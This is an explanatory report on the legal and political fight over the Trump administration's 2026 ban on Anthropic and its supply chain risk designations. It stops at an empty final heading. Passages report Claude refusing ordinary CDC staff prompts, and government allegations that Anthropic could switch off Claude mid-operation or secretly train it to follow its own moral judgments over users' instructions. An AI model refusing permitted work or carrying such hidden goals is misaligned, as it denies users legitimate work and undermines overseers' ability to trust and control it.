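# Reactions in US Politics and Industry to the Trump Administration's Ban on Anthropic

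## What did the Trump administration do to Anthropic in February 2026?

On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, an American company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). Later that afternoon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from defense systems and contracts on national security grounds. The company had refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The orders started a dispute that came to involve members of Congress, rival AI companies, retired military leaders, civil liberties groups and churches.

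### Anthropic and the military before the dispute

Former leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive. Its Claude models are large language models, programs that learn patterns in language from very large collections of data. They can write, analyze documents and produce computer code, and when connected to other software they can carry out tasks with little supervision. In February 2026 Anthropic was valued at $380 billion and had revenue of $14 billion, Michigan Public reported in *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The military contract at stake, worth up to $200 million, was a small part of its business.

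Until then, the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) had raised no security concerns about Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, traces their relationship. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that can analyze Top Secret documents. A Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic to support classified work after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic for up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received contracts of the same size that month, according to Defense One's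 *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026).

At the time of the ban, Claude was the only AI model used in the military's classified systems. Axios reported in *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* that the military had used it in the January raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Its more routine uses included intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Defense officials praised the model to Axios, and one admitted that removing it would be very troublesome.

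### The two restrictions and "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic's usage policy lists things that customers agree not to do with its models. The military's version was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

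In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon now asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which Amodei (2026) explained publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

The first concerned surveillance. Amodei did not object to lawful foreign intelligence work, but he wrote that "using these systems for mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values." He worried about data that the government can already buy without a warrant, such as records of where Americans go, what they read online and whom they associate with. Each record reveals little by itself, but a capable AI system could combine them into a detailed account of anyone's life, across the whole population.

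The second restriction covered weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets." Amodei objected mainly that current AI systems are too unreliable and that their mistakes would endanger soldiers and civilians. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, and he conceded that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

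The Pentagon held that a supplier must allow its AI to be used for "all lawful purposes", without adding limits of its own. On 9 January, Hegseth had issued a memorandum requiring this term in any Pentagon contract for AI services. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lawful use of their tools.

### Why the two sides could not agree

The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the uses Anthropic ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it "has no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policies already barred both. If so, that raises the questions of why the Pentagon would not write the two limits into a contract and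 why Anthropic needed them there.

The dispute was partly about what the word "lawful" allows. Parnell treated mass surveillance of Americans as illegal, while Amodei argued that much of it is legal because the law has not caught up with what AI can do with purchased data. On his reading, a promise to obey the law would still let the Pentagon do much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. An account of the last hours of the talks gives this reading some support. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that Michael's final offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, their web browsing and financial information bought from data brokers. That account rests on a single unnamed source, but if it is right, the two sides disagreed about a real use of Claude and not only about wording.

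The weapons clause raised a similar difficulty, because the Pentagon can change a policy against fully autonomous weapons on its own, whereas a contract term would hold until both parties agreed to drop it. Michael answered that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

The Pentagon also objected to any supplier having a say in how the military uses its products, whatever the limits. Officials argued that what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon is often unclear, and that the military could not settle each case with a private company. They said the military has its own procedures for deciding how to use the tools it buys. Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Michigan Public that contractors do not usually tell the Pentagon how to use their products, since the parties would then have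 to negotiate uses in every contract. He added that this fight was unusual because AI is new and largely untested.

Amodei replied that Anthropic was restricting two broad areas of use and did not want to take part in military decisions. He wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. But in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, later described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way. The judges wrote that this dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

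There was also disagreement over how much power the restrictions gave Anthropic in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the military usage policy as purely a matter of contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model. But Anthropic does train its models to decline some tasks, and the D.C. Circuit noted that this had stopped requests from government users more than once. Government lawyers pointed to a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some of the staff's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

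### The last week of February

On 24 February, Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president compel companies to supply what national defense needs.

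On **26 February**, Amodei publicly refused, writing, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the transition if it did. Michael responded on X by calling Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" who wanted to control the US military.

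Trump acted before Hegseth on 27 February, although accounts of the day differ on the order. Trump posted on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. Eastern time, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour after Trump and referred twice to what the president had already announced.

Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company in a post that directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and said the government would not do business with it again. He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase out the products. He wrote that if Anthropic did not help during that period, he would use the full power of the presidency to make it comply, "with major civil and criminal consequences to follow."

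Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance and betrayal, and wrote that its real aim was "veto power" over how the military conducts its operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also announced that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Neither man cited a law authorizing these steps. When Hegseth posted, Michael was on the phone with Anthropic, still offering a deal, according to the person who spoke to Axios.

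The General Services Administration, which manages contracts for all agencies, said the same day that it would remove Anthropic from its purchasing lists. It also ended an August 2025 agreement that had made Claude available to all three branches of government. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the military's classified systems.

### What the supply chain risk designation covered

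Governments worry about supply chains because a hostile state could reach their computers through a product they buy. A supplier might, for instance, hide a flaw in its software or pass data to a foreign intelligence service. American supply chain laws let officials exclude such a supplier before any damage occurs. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) cites the examples Congress considered when it passed one of these laws in 2018: Kaspersky, a Russian maker of security software, and Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. According to the brief, the only publicly known use of that law before 2026 was against a Swiss company with ties to Russia. Judge Lin found that the government had never before applied the supply chain risk label to an American company.

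Hegseth's announcement on X needed a formal finding behind it. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, both signed by Hegseth and dated the day before, each resting on a different statute:

- **10 U.S.C. § 3252** allows the defense secretary to keep a supplier's products out of certain sensitive military systems in order to reduce supply chain risk.
- **41 U.S.C. § 4713**, part of the 2018 law, allows the head of a federal agency to bar a supplier of information technology from the agency's contracts and subcontracts for the same reason.

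The two statutes define the risk similarly, but one difference later mattered in court. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes one definition as referring to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while § 4713 refers to "any person." Both statutes also require the official to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 normally requires the agency to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it acts, but the agency's head may act first where national security is urgent, and Hegseth relied on that exception.

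These formal designations were much narrower than the announcement of 27 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that, under Hegseth's post, a company that used Claude to run its customer service chatbot could not have been a defense contractor. The letters covered only suppliers' work for the military. The next day, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the § 3252 letter applied to customers' use of Claude "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts, and that their other dealings with Anthropic could continue. Microsoft's lawyers likewise said that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. In a court filing of 19 March, quoted by Anthropic, the government said the § 4713 designation barred contractors from using Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts."

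The exclusion covered all of Anthropic's products that fell under the statutes, and a memorandum of 6 March required every part of the Pentagon to remove them within 180 days. The Pentagon also canceled the agreement worth up to $200 million. Trump's separate order to the civilian agencies applied whether or not the products had any military use. Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer have used Claude to design its website.

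### Later events, March to October 2026

- **9 March:** Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit to review the § 4713 designation, and sues in federal court in San Francisco over the February orders and the § 3252 designation.
- **26 March:** In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), Judge Lin suspends the February orders and the § 3252 designation while the case continues. The Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.
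- **2 April:** The government's appeal against that order reaches the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.
- **April:** The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the § 4713 designation, which stays in force.
- **19 May:** The D.C. Circuit hears oral argument.
- **27 August:** Lin rules that the February orders and the § 3252 designation were unlawful.
- **25 September:** The D.C. Circuit upholds the § 4713 designation, with one of its three judges dissenting.
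- **By early October:** The Pentagon says that it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

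## Why did a former Trump adviser call the ban "attempted corporate murder"?

The phrase came from Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from major investors and the companies that supply its computing power. The formal designations of early March were too narrow to do that. Ball still held that the government had punished a company for declining its terms, and legal scholars made related arguments about the statutes Hegseth relied on.

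### Dean Ball and his posts of 27 February

Ball is a Republican who advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on AI. In *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, the New York Times interviewer Ezra Klein called him the "primary staff drafter" of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. By February 2026 he had left government for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and was writing a newsletter called Hyperdimensional. He had no obvious stake in Anthropic's success, and in June he announced he would join its rival OpenAI, according to the foundation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026).

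In his best-known post on X from 27 February, Ball wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to divest from Anthropic "if Hegseth gets his way." "This is simply attempted ..." he wrote, adding that he could not recommend investing in American AI or starting an AI company in the United States. In another post he called the move "a psychotic power grab" and "almost surely illegal." He also wrote that the federal government was now "the most aggressive regulator of artificial intelligence in the world." Axios' *Former Trump official* quotes these posts without giving their times, so their exact order is uncertain, but the "corporate murder" post almost certainly followed Hegseth's announcement, since it describes what would happen if he got his way.

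### How the announcement could have destroyed Anthropic

Ball's post leaves out most of the steps in his argument, which starts from Hegseth's statement that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are major Pentagon contractors. Ball assumed that the ban would also reach Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and Hegseth's wording was broad enough to make that plausible. Each company would then have had to choose between the military and Anthropic. The choice would not have been easy for Amazon, whose $8 billion investment in Anthropic was now worth nearly $70 billion.

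If holding shares counts as commercial activity, a company that chose the military over Anthropic would have had to sell its Anthropic shares. This is the only consequence Ball spelled out, and it is the weaker part of the case. Hegseth did not mention shares, and a company that keeps its stock is arguably not conducting activity with Anthropic. A sale also would not have taken back money Anthropic had already received, although it could have lowered Anthropic's value and made new funding harder to find.

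The loss of computing power would have been far more serious. Anthropic needs large data centers to train its models and answer customers' requests, and Amazon and Google rent it much of that capacity, which is plainly a commercial activity. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, stated the consequence that Ball had left out: if the two suppliers withdrew, "Anthropic loses the compute it needs to operate." Michael Endrias was a law student at Howard University. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer, has since taken leave to work at Anthropic. Discussing the same point in a podcast recorded on 2 March, *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk* (Wittes and Rozenshtein, 2026), Rozenshtein called the announcement "effectively a death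 sentence" if read as broadly as possible. A replacement supplier would have needed data centers on a similar scale and no business with the military, and it is hard to think of a company that met both conditions.

Ball thought Hegseth meant to destroy the company. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* reports that Ball told the Atlantic Hegseth had announced "a desire to kill Anthropic." The effect on a company so dependent on military contractors was easy to foresee. But Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, which it could hardly have done if its suppliers had left at once. His under secretary was also still offering Anthropic a deal when the announcement appeared. Both facts suggest that Hegseth's threat was at least partly meant to apply pressure.

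### What the law allowed

Hegseth lacked the power assumed in the first step of the argument. Under § 3252, the defense secretary may keep a risky supplier out of the bidding for certain sensitive systems, reject it when evaluating bids, or direct a contractor not to use it as a subcontractor on such a system. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that these powers do not cover what contractors buy for their own purposes or what they sell. Just Security's *The War on Anthropic* makes the same objection, calling the measure a "government-compelled secondary boycott," in which the government forces others to shun its target.

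In a post on X, Hegseth announced a wider boycott of Anthropic, an American company, than Congress had enacted against China's Huawei. Congress had to pass a separate law to stop federal agencies from contracting with companies that relied on Huawei's equipment. Even that law, Rozenshtein told Wittes, did not forbid contractors to sell to Huawei.

The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, argued that the broad ban could have caused major disruption and a stock market crash if Anthropic had not quickly obtained a court order against it. That danger receded on 4 March, when Anthropic received the formal designations, which covered only suppliers' work for the military. Amazon and Google could keep their shares in Anthropic and continue selling it computing power.

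"Attempted corporate murder" is therefore a fair description of what Hegseth announced, if one takes him at his word, but not of the formal designations. Ball drew much the same distinction between the ban Hegseth had threatened and the one he had issued in an EconTalk podcast interview of 12 March (Hoover Institution, 2026). But he did not accept that the Pentagon was backing down. In a post that Zvi quotes, he wrote that "Hegseth's threat was far broader than his power" and that the Pentagon was now using § 3252 as fully as it could. Before 27 February, he added, he would have called exactly this outcome the worst case. He had believed the larger threat because he takes "the guy who runs the biggest military on Earth at his word."

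Ball objects to the narrower designation mainly because of its indirect effects. Microsoft sells Windows and Word to the Pentagon. If its programmers used Claude to maintain that software, the Pentagon might treat this as using Claude on a military contract. Apple and Salesforce could face the same problem, and a startup that hoped for Pentagon business might avoid Claude from the start. Ball asked his interviewer, Russ Roberts, to imagine that the Pentagon had barred its contractors from using Windows in military work in the early 1990s, and wondered whether Microsoft would have become what it is today. He also mentioned an allegation in Anthropic's lawsuit that officials were calling the company's customers and urging them to leave. He said such informal pressure is very hard to challenge in court.

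Others expected less damage. Zvi condemned the designation as strongly as Ball did, but thought Anthropic would lose only a tiny fraction of its revenue. Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *What TikTok and Huawei Can Teach Anthropic*, wrote that Washington's attacks on Chinese technology companies had usually done "remarkably little lasting damage." On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. However, the court was judging the formal designation, not the announcement that had prompted Ball's posts.

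### Property rights, investors and China

Ball set out his wider objections on 2 March in an essay, "Clawed," and then in interviews. He accepted that the Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms. *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that the Pentagon's "rational response" would have been to cancel the contract and state publicly that such limits were unacceptable. He told Roberts that the government had gone further and was threatening to destroy any company that would not do business on its terms, which he called "a kind of usurpation of private property." He also thought the First Amendment was at stake because officials kept bringing up Anthropic's supposed liberal politics.

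On this view, even a narrow designation does harm. In the essay, quoted by Gizmodo, Ball argued that the government was treating Anthropic like a foreign adversary, and in some ways worse, "simply for refusing to capitulate to their terms of business." He noted that the government had not designated DeepSeek or other Chinese AI developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* makes the same point and adds that American defense contractors now faced greater regulatory risk in using American AI.

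Ball's warning to investors reflected the enormous sums that companies like Anthropic must raise to develop AI. He expected investors to hesitate if an official could threaten a company's survival over a contract, which would make it harder for the United States to keep its lead in AI. He also feared that American companies would lose trust abroad. Foreign customers are wary of Chinese technology companies, he said, partly because they regard the companies as assets of the Chinese military. When he worked in government, he used to tell foreign officials who worried about the swings in American politics to think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft, not Washington. That reassurance works only if American companies are independent of their government.

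The warning about capital was a prediction, and Zvi doubted even in March that Anthropic would have to pay much more to raise money. Ball's claim about the world's most aggressive regulator is also hard to defend as stated, because the European Union's AI Act covers far more companies and uses than a ban on one supplier. The claim makes better sense as a judgment of severity, since Hegseth had threatened to cut a company off from much of its market without a hearing.

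Ball criticized Anthropic too. He told Roberts there was "some truth" in the complaint that the company was using a private contract to set public policy. If the two restrictions mattered so much to its leaders, he said, they should have refused to sell to the military in 2024 and waited for Congress to write the restrictions into law. He was more skeptical of the government's claim that Anthropic had threatened to withdraw Claude during military operations, and he wanted to see whether government lawyers would repeat it under oath. Whether or not anyone had made such a threat, the D.C. Circuit described a dispute over an ongoing operation that gave officials some reason to worry about reliability.

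### Could Claude be both essential and dangerous?

Other critics repeated Amodei's charge that Hegseth had contradicted himself by threatening both to force Anthropic to supply Claude and to exclude the company as a danger.

Rozenshtein told Wittes that under the Defense Production Act, the government can put its own orders first and require a company to sell it standard goods and services, though the government must pay for them. It is unsettled whether the government can also demand an entirely new product. Rozenshtein had expected Hegseth to use this law, and thought the government would have had a good legal case for getting the existing Claude on different terms. But such an order presupposes that the country needs the product, while § 3252 requires the government to find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security.

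Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed to other facts that were hard to reconcile with an urgent danger. Hegseth was willing to keep Claude in military networks for another six months, and the Wall Street Journal had reported that American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump's order. The two men compared the government's position to the joke in *Annie Hall* about complaining that the food is terrible and the portions are too small. The inconsistency mattered legally because a court can set aside a government decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the reasons for it contradict each other.

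Rozenshtein himself suggested that a government lawyer might say the danger came from the contract, not the software. On this account, Claude was intolerable while the military might have to call Amodei for permission, but would be acceptable without the two restrictions. Compelling the company to supply Claude and excluding the company would then be two ways of removing the same risk, which answers the charge of contradiction. The six-month delay is not absurd either, because the military had no other AI model on its classified systems, and Ball agreed that national security would suffer if Claude disappeared overnight.

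Rozenshtein did not think the reply would satisfy § 3252, which concerns an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon knew about the two restrictions when it signed the contract, and an open contract term is not sabotage. If it were, he and Endrias argued, the Pentagon could call any limit it disliked a supply chain risk. But they conceded that a supplier that can restrict uses during an operation creates a real reliability problem.

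Only part of this analysis held up. Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted that the designation would not survive in court, and in August Judge Lin ruled the § 3252 designation unlawful. But the government won under § 4713, whose definition of the risk is not limited to an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit on 25 September that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority," since balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein had treated § 4713 as a slower route that required 30 days' notice, but Hegseth used its exception for urgent cases.

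### Rozenshtein's warning of partial nationalization

Endrias and Rozenshtein saw a single policy behind the two threats. The government would seize the technology or, failing that, destroy the company, so that no later AI developer would dare to negotiate. They described this as close to "the beginning of a partial nationalization of the AI industry." Nationalization usually means state ownership, but here the state would decide how a product is used while private investors kept paying to develop it. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the phrase describes where they thought his threats were leading.

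Rozenshtein was open to public control of AI. He told Wittes that he was "very sympathetic" to the view that the military should decide how to use its own tools. He also expected the extent of nationalization to become the most important question in AI regulation over the next several years, because he thought no government would stand by while a few people in San Francisco built something so powerful. But he objected to a defense secretary and a chief executive settling the question in a contract dispute. He thought Congress should decide it.

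### The briefs that Ball and Rozenshtein supported

Both men also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit with amicus briefs, written arguments from people who are not parties to a case. Ball joined one on 12 March with the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress (another think tank), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and several others. Tim Hwang, the foundation's general counsel, filed it with help from a colleague, Sam Roland. Rozenshtein filed his own brief on 13 March.

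Its tone was very different from that of Ball's posts. *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Hwang and Roland, 2026) argues that Congress gave the Pentagon substantial power over supply chain risks, and that this power "deserves serious respect." But Congress also required officials to consult, give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, make written findings and inform Congress before excluding a supplier. Hwang and Roland found no evidence in the record that the Pentagon had done all this. They asked the judges to decide only that question and to leave the Pentagon's lawful powers intact. If the judges needed more information, they could order the government to hand over its original documents, under seal if necessary.

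The brief particularly emphasizes the finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Ball's main point is similar, since canceling the contract was the obvious milder step. But cancellation might not have been enough. Defense agencies first used Claude through Palantir, and ending Anthropic's own contract would not by itself have removed Claude from products that other companies sold to the Pentagon. Readers commenting on Ball's essay say he also suggested new guidance under the Pentagon's procurement rules, which might have covered those products without a designation.

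The D.C. Circuit accepted the brief on 8 April, the same day it declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. Ball and the others filed a new version two weeks later with three more signatories, but it did not change the result. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November.

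## How did the administration and its allies defend the ban?

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, had led its talks with Anthropic and became the main public defender of the ban. He argued that officials who answer to voters should decide which lawful purposes the military uses a tool for, and that a supplier that could refuse tasks or change its product might fail the military during an operation. Government lawyers relied mostly on the second argument. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, combined the two arguments.

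### The argument from democracy

Michael made the first argument to reporters at a microelectronics conference in mid-February, before Hegseth's ultimatum. He said that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and people comply. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports his view that a company that adds its own limits is making policy "above and beyond what Congress has passed," and "that is not democratic."

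Michael accepted some safeguards but wanted them "tuned for military applications," arguing that a company that sells AI to the military should expect the military to fight with it. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* (2026), he hoped Anthropic would "cross the Rubicon," or commit itself for good, by accepting that existing law governs how the military uses AI. He made no threats that day and counted Anthropic among America's "national champions." He also compared the moment to 2018, when Google left Project Maven, a military AI program, after its employees protested. Google later returned to military work, and Michael hoped Anthropic would come round too. However, the Pentagon did not designate Google a supply chain risk when it left.

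One could reply that a company that refuses to sell its product for two uses isn't making policy for anyone else. Rozenshtein, who shared Michael's view that the military should control its own tools, told Wittes that suppliers attach conditions to software all the time. He thought Anthropic had every right to insist on its terms and the government had every right to say "no thank you."

Michael's argument is stronger when the military has no alternative supplier, because a contract term for the only available product limits it much as a regulation would, without any legislator having voted for it. Claude was the only model on the military's classified networks. An official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that replacing it quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government uses.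 *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) is named for the point when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic was. However, the Pentagon was already negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI about classified work, so this dependence was unlikely to last.

Michael called the two restrictions "red herrings." He told the technology publication Pirate Wires (2026) on 5 March that the Pentagon is not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, and that mass surveillance is "not our business." But the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon and, as Rozenshtein noted, conducts a great deal of lawful surveillance. Michael also asked why Anthropic, which buys databases and scrapes the internet to build its models, would deny the Pentagon the same kind of data. That is a fair question about consistency, but it also suggests that he did want to use purchased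 data, the practice Amodei worried about.

### Drone swarms, missiles and exceptions

Michael's best examples concerned weapons. He told Pirate Wires that when he first read Anthropic's contract language, he found 25 pages of things he could not do, including planning strikes with missiles or bombs. He thought the terms would have suited an insurance company like GEICO. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions in the talks that followed, and the argument narrowed to autonomy.

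Michael put hypothetical cases to Anthropic's negotiators. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while everyone is asleep, and only an AI system firing a laser could react in time. In another, a barrage of hypersonic missiles leaves 90 seconds to respond. He raised similar problems about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense system, which would place some of its weapons in space. Its software might have to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose an interceptor before any person could. Michael also feared that China would give its drones and underwater vehicles this kind of autonomy, and he wanted "a reliable, steady partner" to help him compete, according to The Republic.

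Michael said that Anthropic granted an exception for the drone swarm and was open to one for the missiles, but told him to call each time he needed an exception. He treated this as a demand for a role in military operations. In a memo of 2 March recommending the designation, he wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain." He later said in a sworn declaration, cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to seek authorization in real time.

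Anthropic called this account "patently false." Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm the account. He later wrote on X that 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he "would consider an exception" for a missile attack that would kill millions of Americans. That claim is milder, since considering an exception during a negotiation is different from asking for a phone call while missiles are in the air.

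No commander could work with such a rule, if Anthropic did propose it. Even if it did not, Michael had a good point that written exceptions require negotiators to foresee every emergency. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he said. "All lawful purposes" avoids this problem by leaving the judgment to whoever is in command at the time. But the missile cases support only a general exception for defense against incoming weapons, which would need no phone call. They do not show why the Pentagon had to be free to use Claude in autonomous weapons that attack, and they have no bearing on surveillance.

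### The question about the Maduro raid

Michael called the Maduro raid, in which the military used Claude through Palantir, the "trigger point" in the talks. He told Pirate Wires that some time after the raid, a senior Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir how Claude had been used. Michael saw this as an attempt to obtain classified information. He also said the company had implied that it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail to stop an operation it disliked. "You're putting real lives at risk," he said.

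According to Michael, a senior Palantir executive reported the conversation to the Pentagon out of worry about future military operations. Palantir also had reason to worry for itself, because a sudden withdrawal of Claude could have disrupted the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs and the military uses in planning and intelligence. The executive's report is the clearest sign in Michael's account that part of the defense technology industry shared his fears about reliability, but it is not evidence that the executive wanted the government to blacklist Anthropic.

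Anthropic denied this story too, and said it had raised nothing with its partners beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters." The government's evidence in the California case did not settle what the executive had meant by the question. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said it might have concerned Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else, and that Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use. The government did not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to the use.

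Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted Anthropic to work with the military, but she told DefenseScoop that she could not see why a question from the company should upset anyone. Because the technology "fails in unpredictable ways," she said, its maker might well ask what a customer is trying to do with it. A defense official who heard secondhand that a supplier was questioning a raid could reasonably ask for an assurance, and Amodei had given one.

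### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael's four-page memo of 2 March was the only analysis behind the § 3252 designation. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behavior, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that the model could "drift," or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party."

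The government repeated much of this on 17 March in its first response to the California lawsuit, a 40-page filing. Its lawyers wrote that giving Anthropic access to the military's systems would create "unacceptable risk" and that AI systems are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. In a declaration dated the same day, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

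Anthropic answered that Claude does not change once a contractor has installed it in a military system, and that the company cannot then alter it or turn it off. To replace it, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. The company told the D.C. Circuit in April that it had no "kill switch," according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In the California case, the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

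Michael's next declaration, dated 24 March, covered only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers wrote in later briefs, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern." They now warned of "model poisoning," meaning that Anthropic might secretly train a future version of its model to follow "its moral and policy judgments" instead of users' instructions.

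This version is harder to dismiss because even the developers of AI models cannot fully explain how they work, and testers can check only the situations they think of. The lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which show that a customer may discover a model's limits only by running into them. But those refusals were visible, and the government had no example of Anthropic secretly altering a model. It also did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss such a change.

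Unpredictability could not justify singling out Anthropic either, because it affects every large AI model. According to the court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. The government said the difference was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of what Michael's memo called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

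That explanation made it harder to deny that officials were punishing speech. In March the Justice Department argued that Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions "is conduct, not protected speech," in a filing quoted by RTÉ. The department later added that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying anything in public. That may well be true, but Michael had listed the company's public statements among the reasons the risk had grown.

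He wrote on X that Judge Lin's order of 26 March contained "dozens of factual errors" and interfered with the president's role as commander in chief during a conflict, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. He said the administration still regarded Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

### The America First Policy Institute's brief

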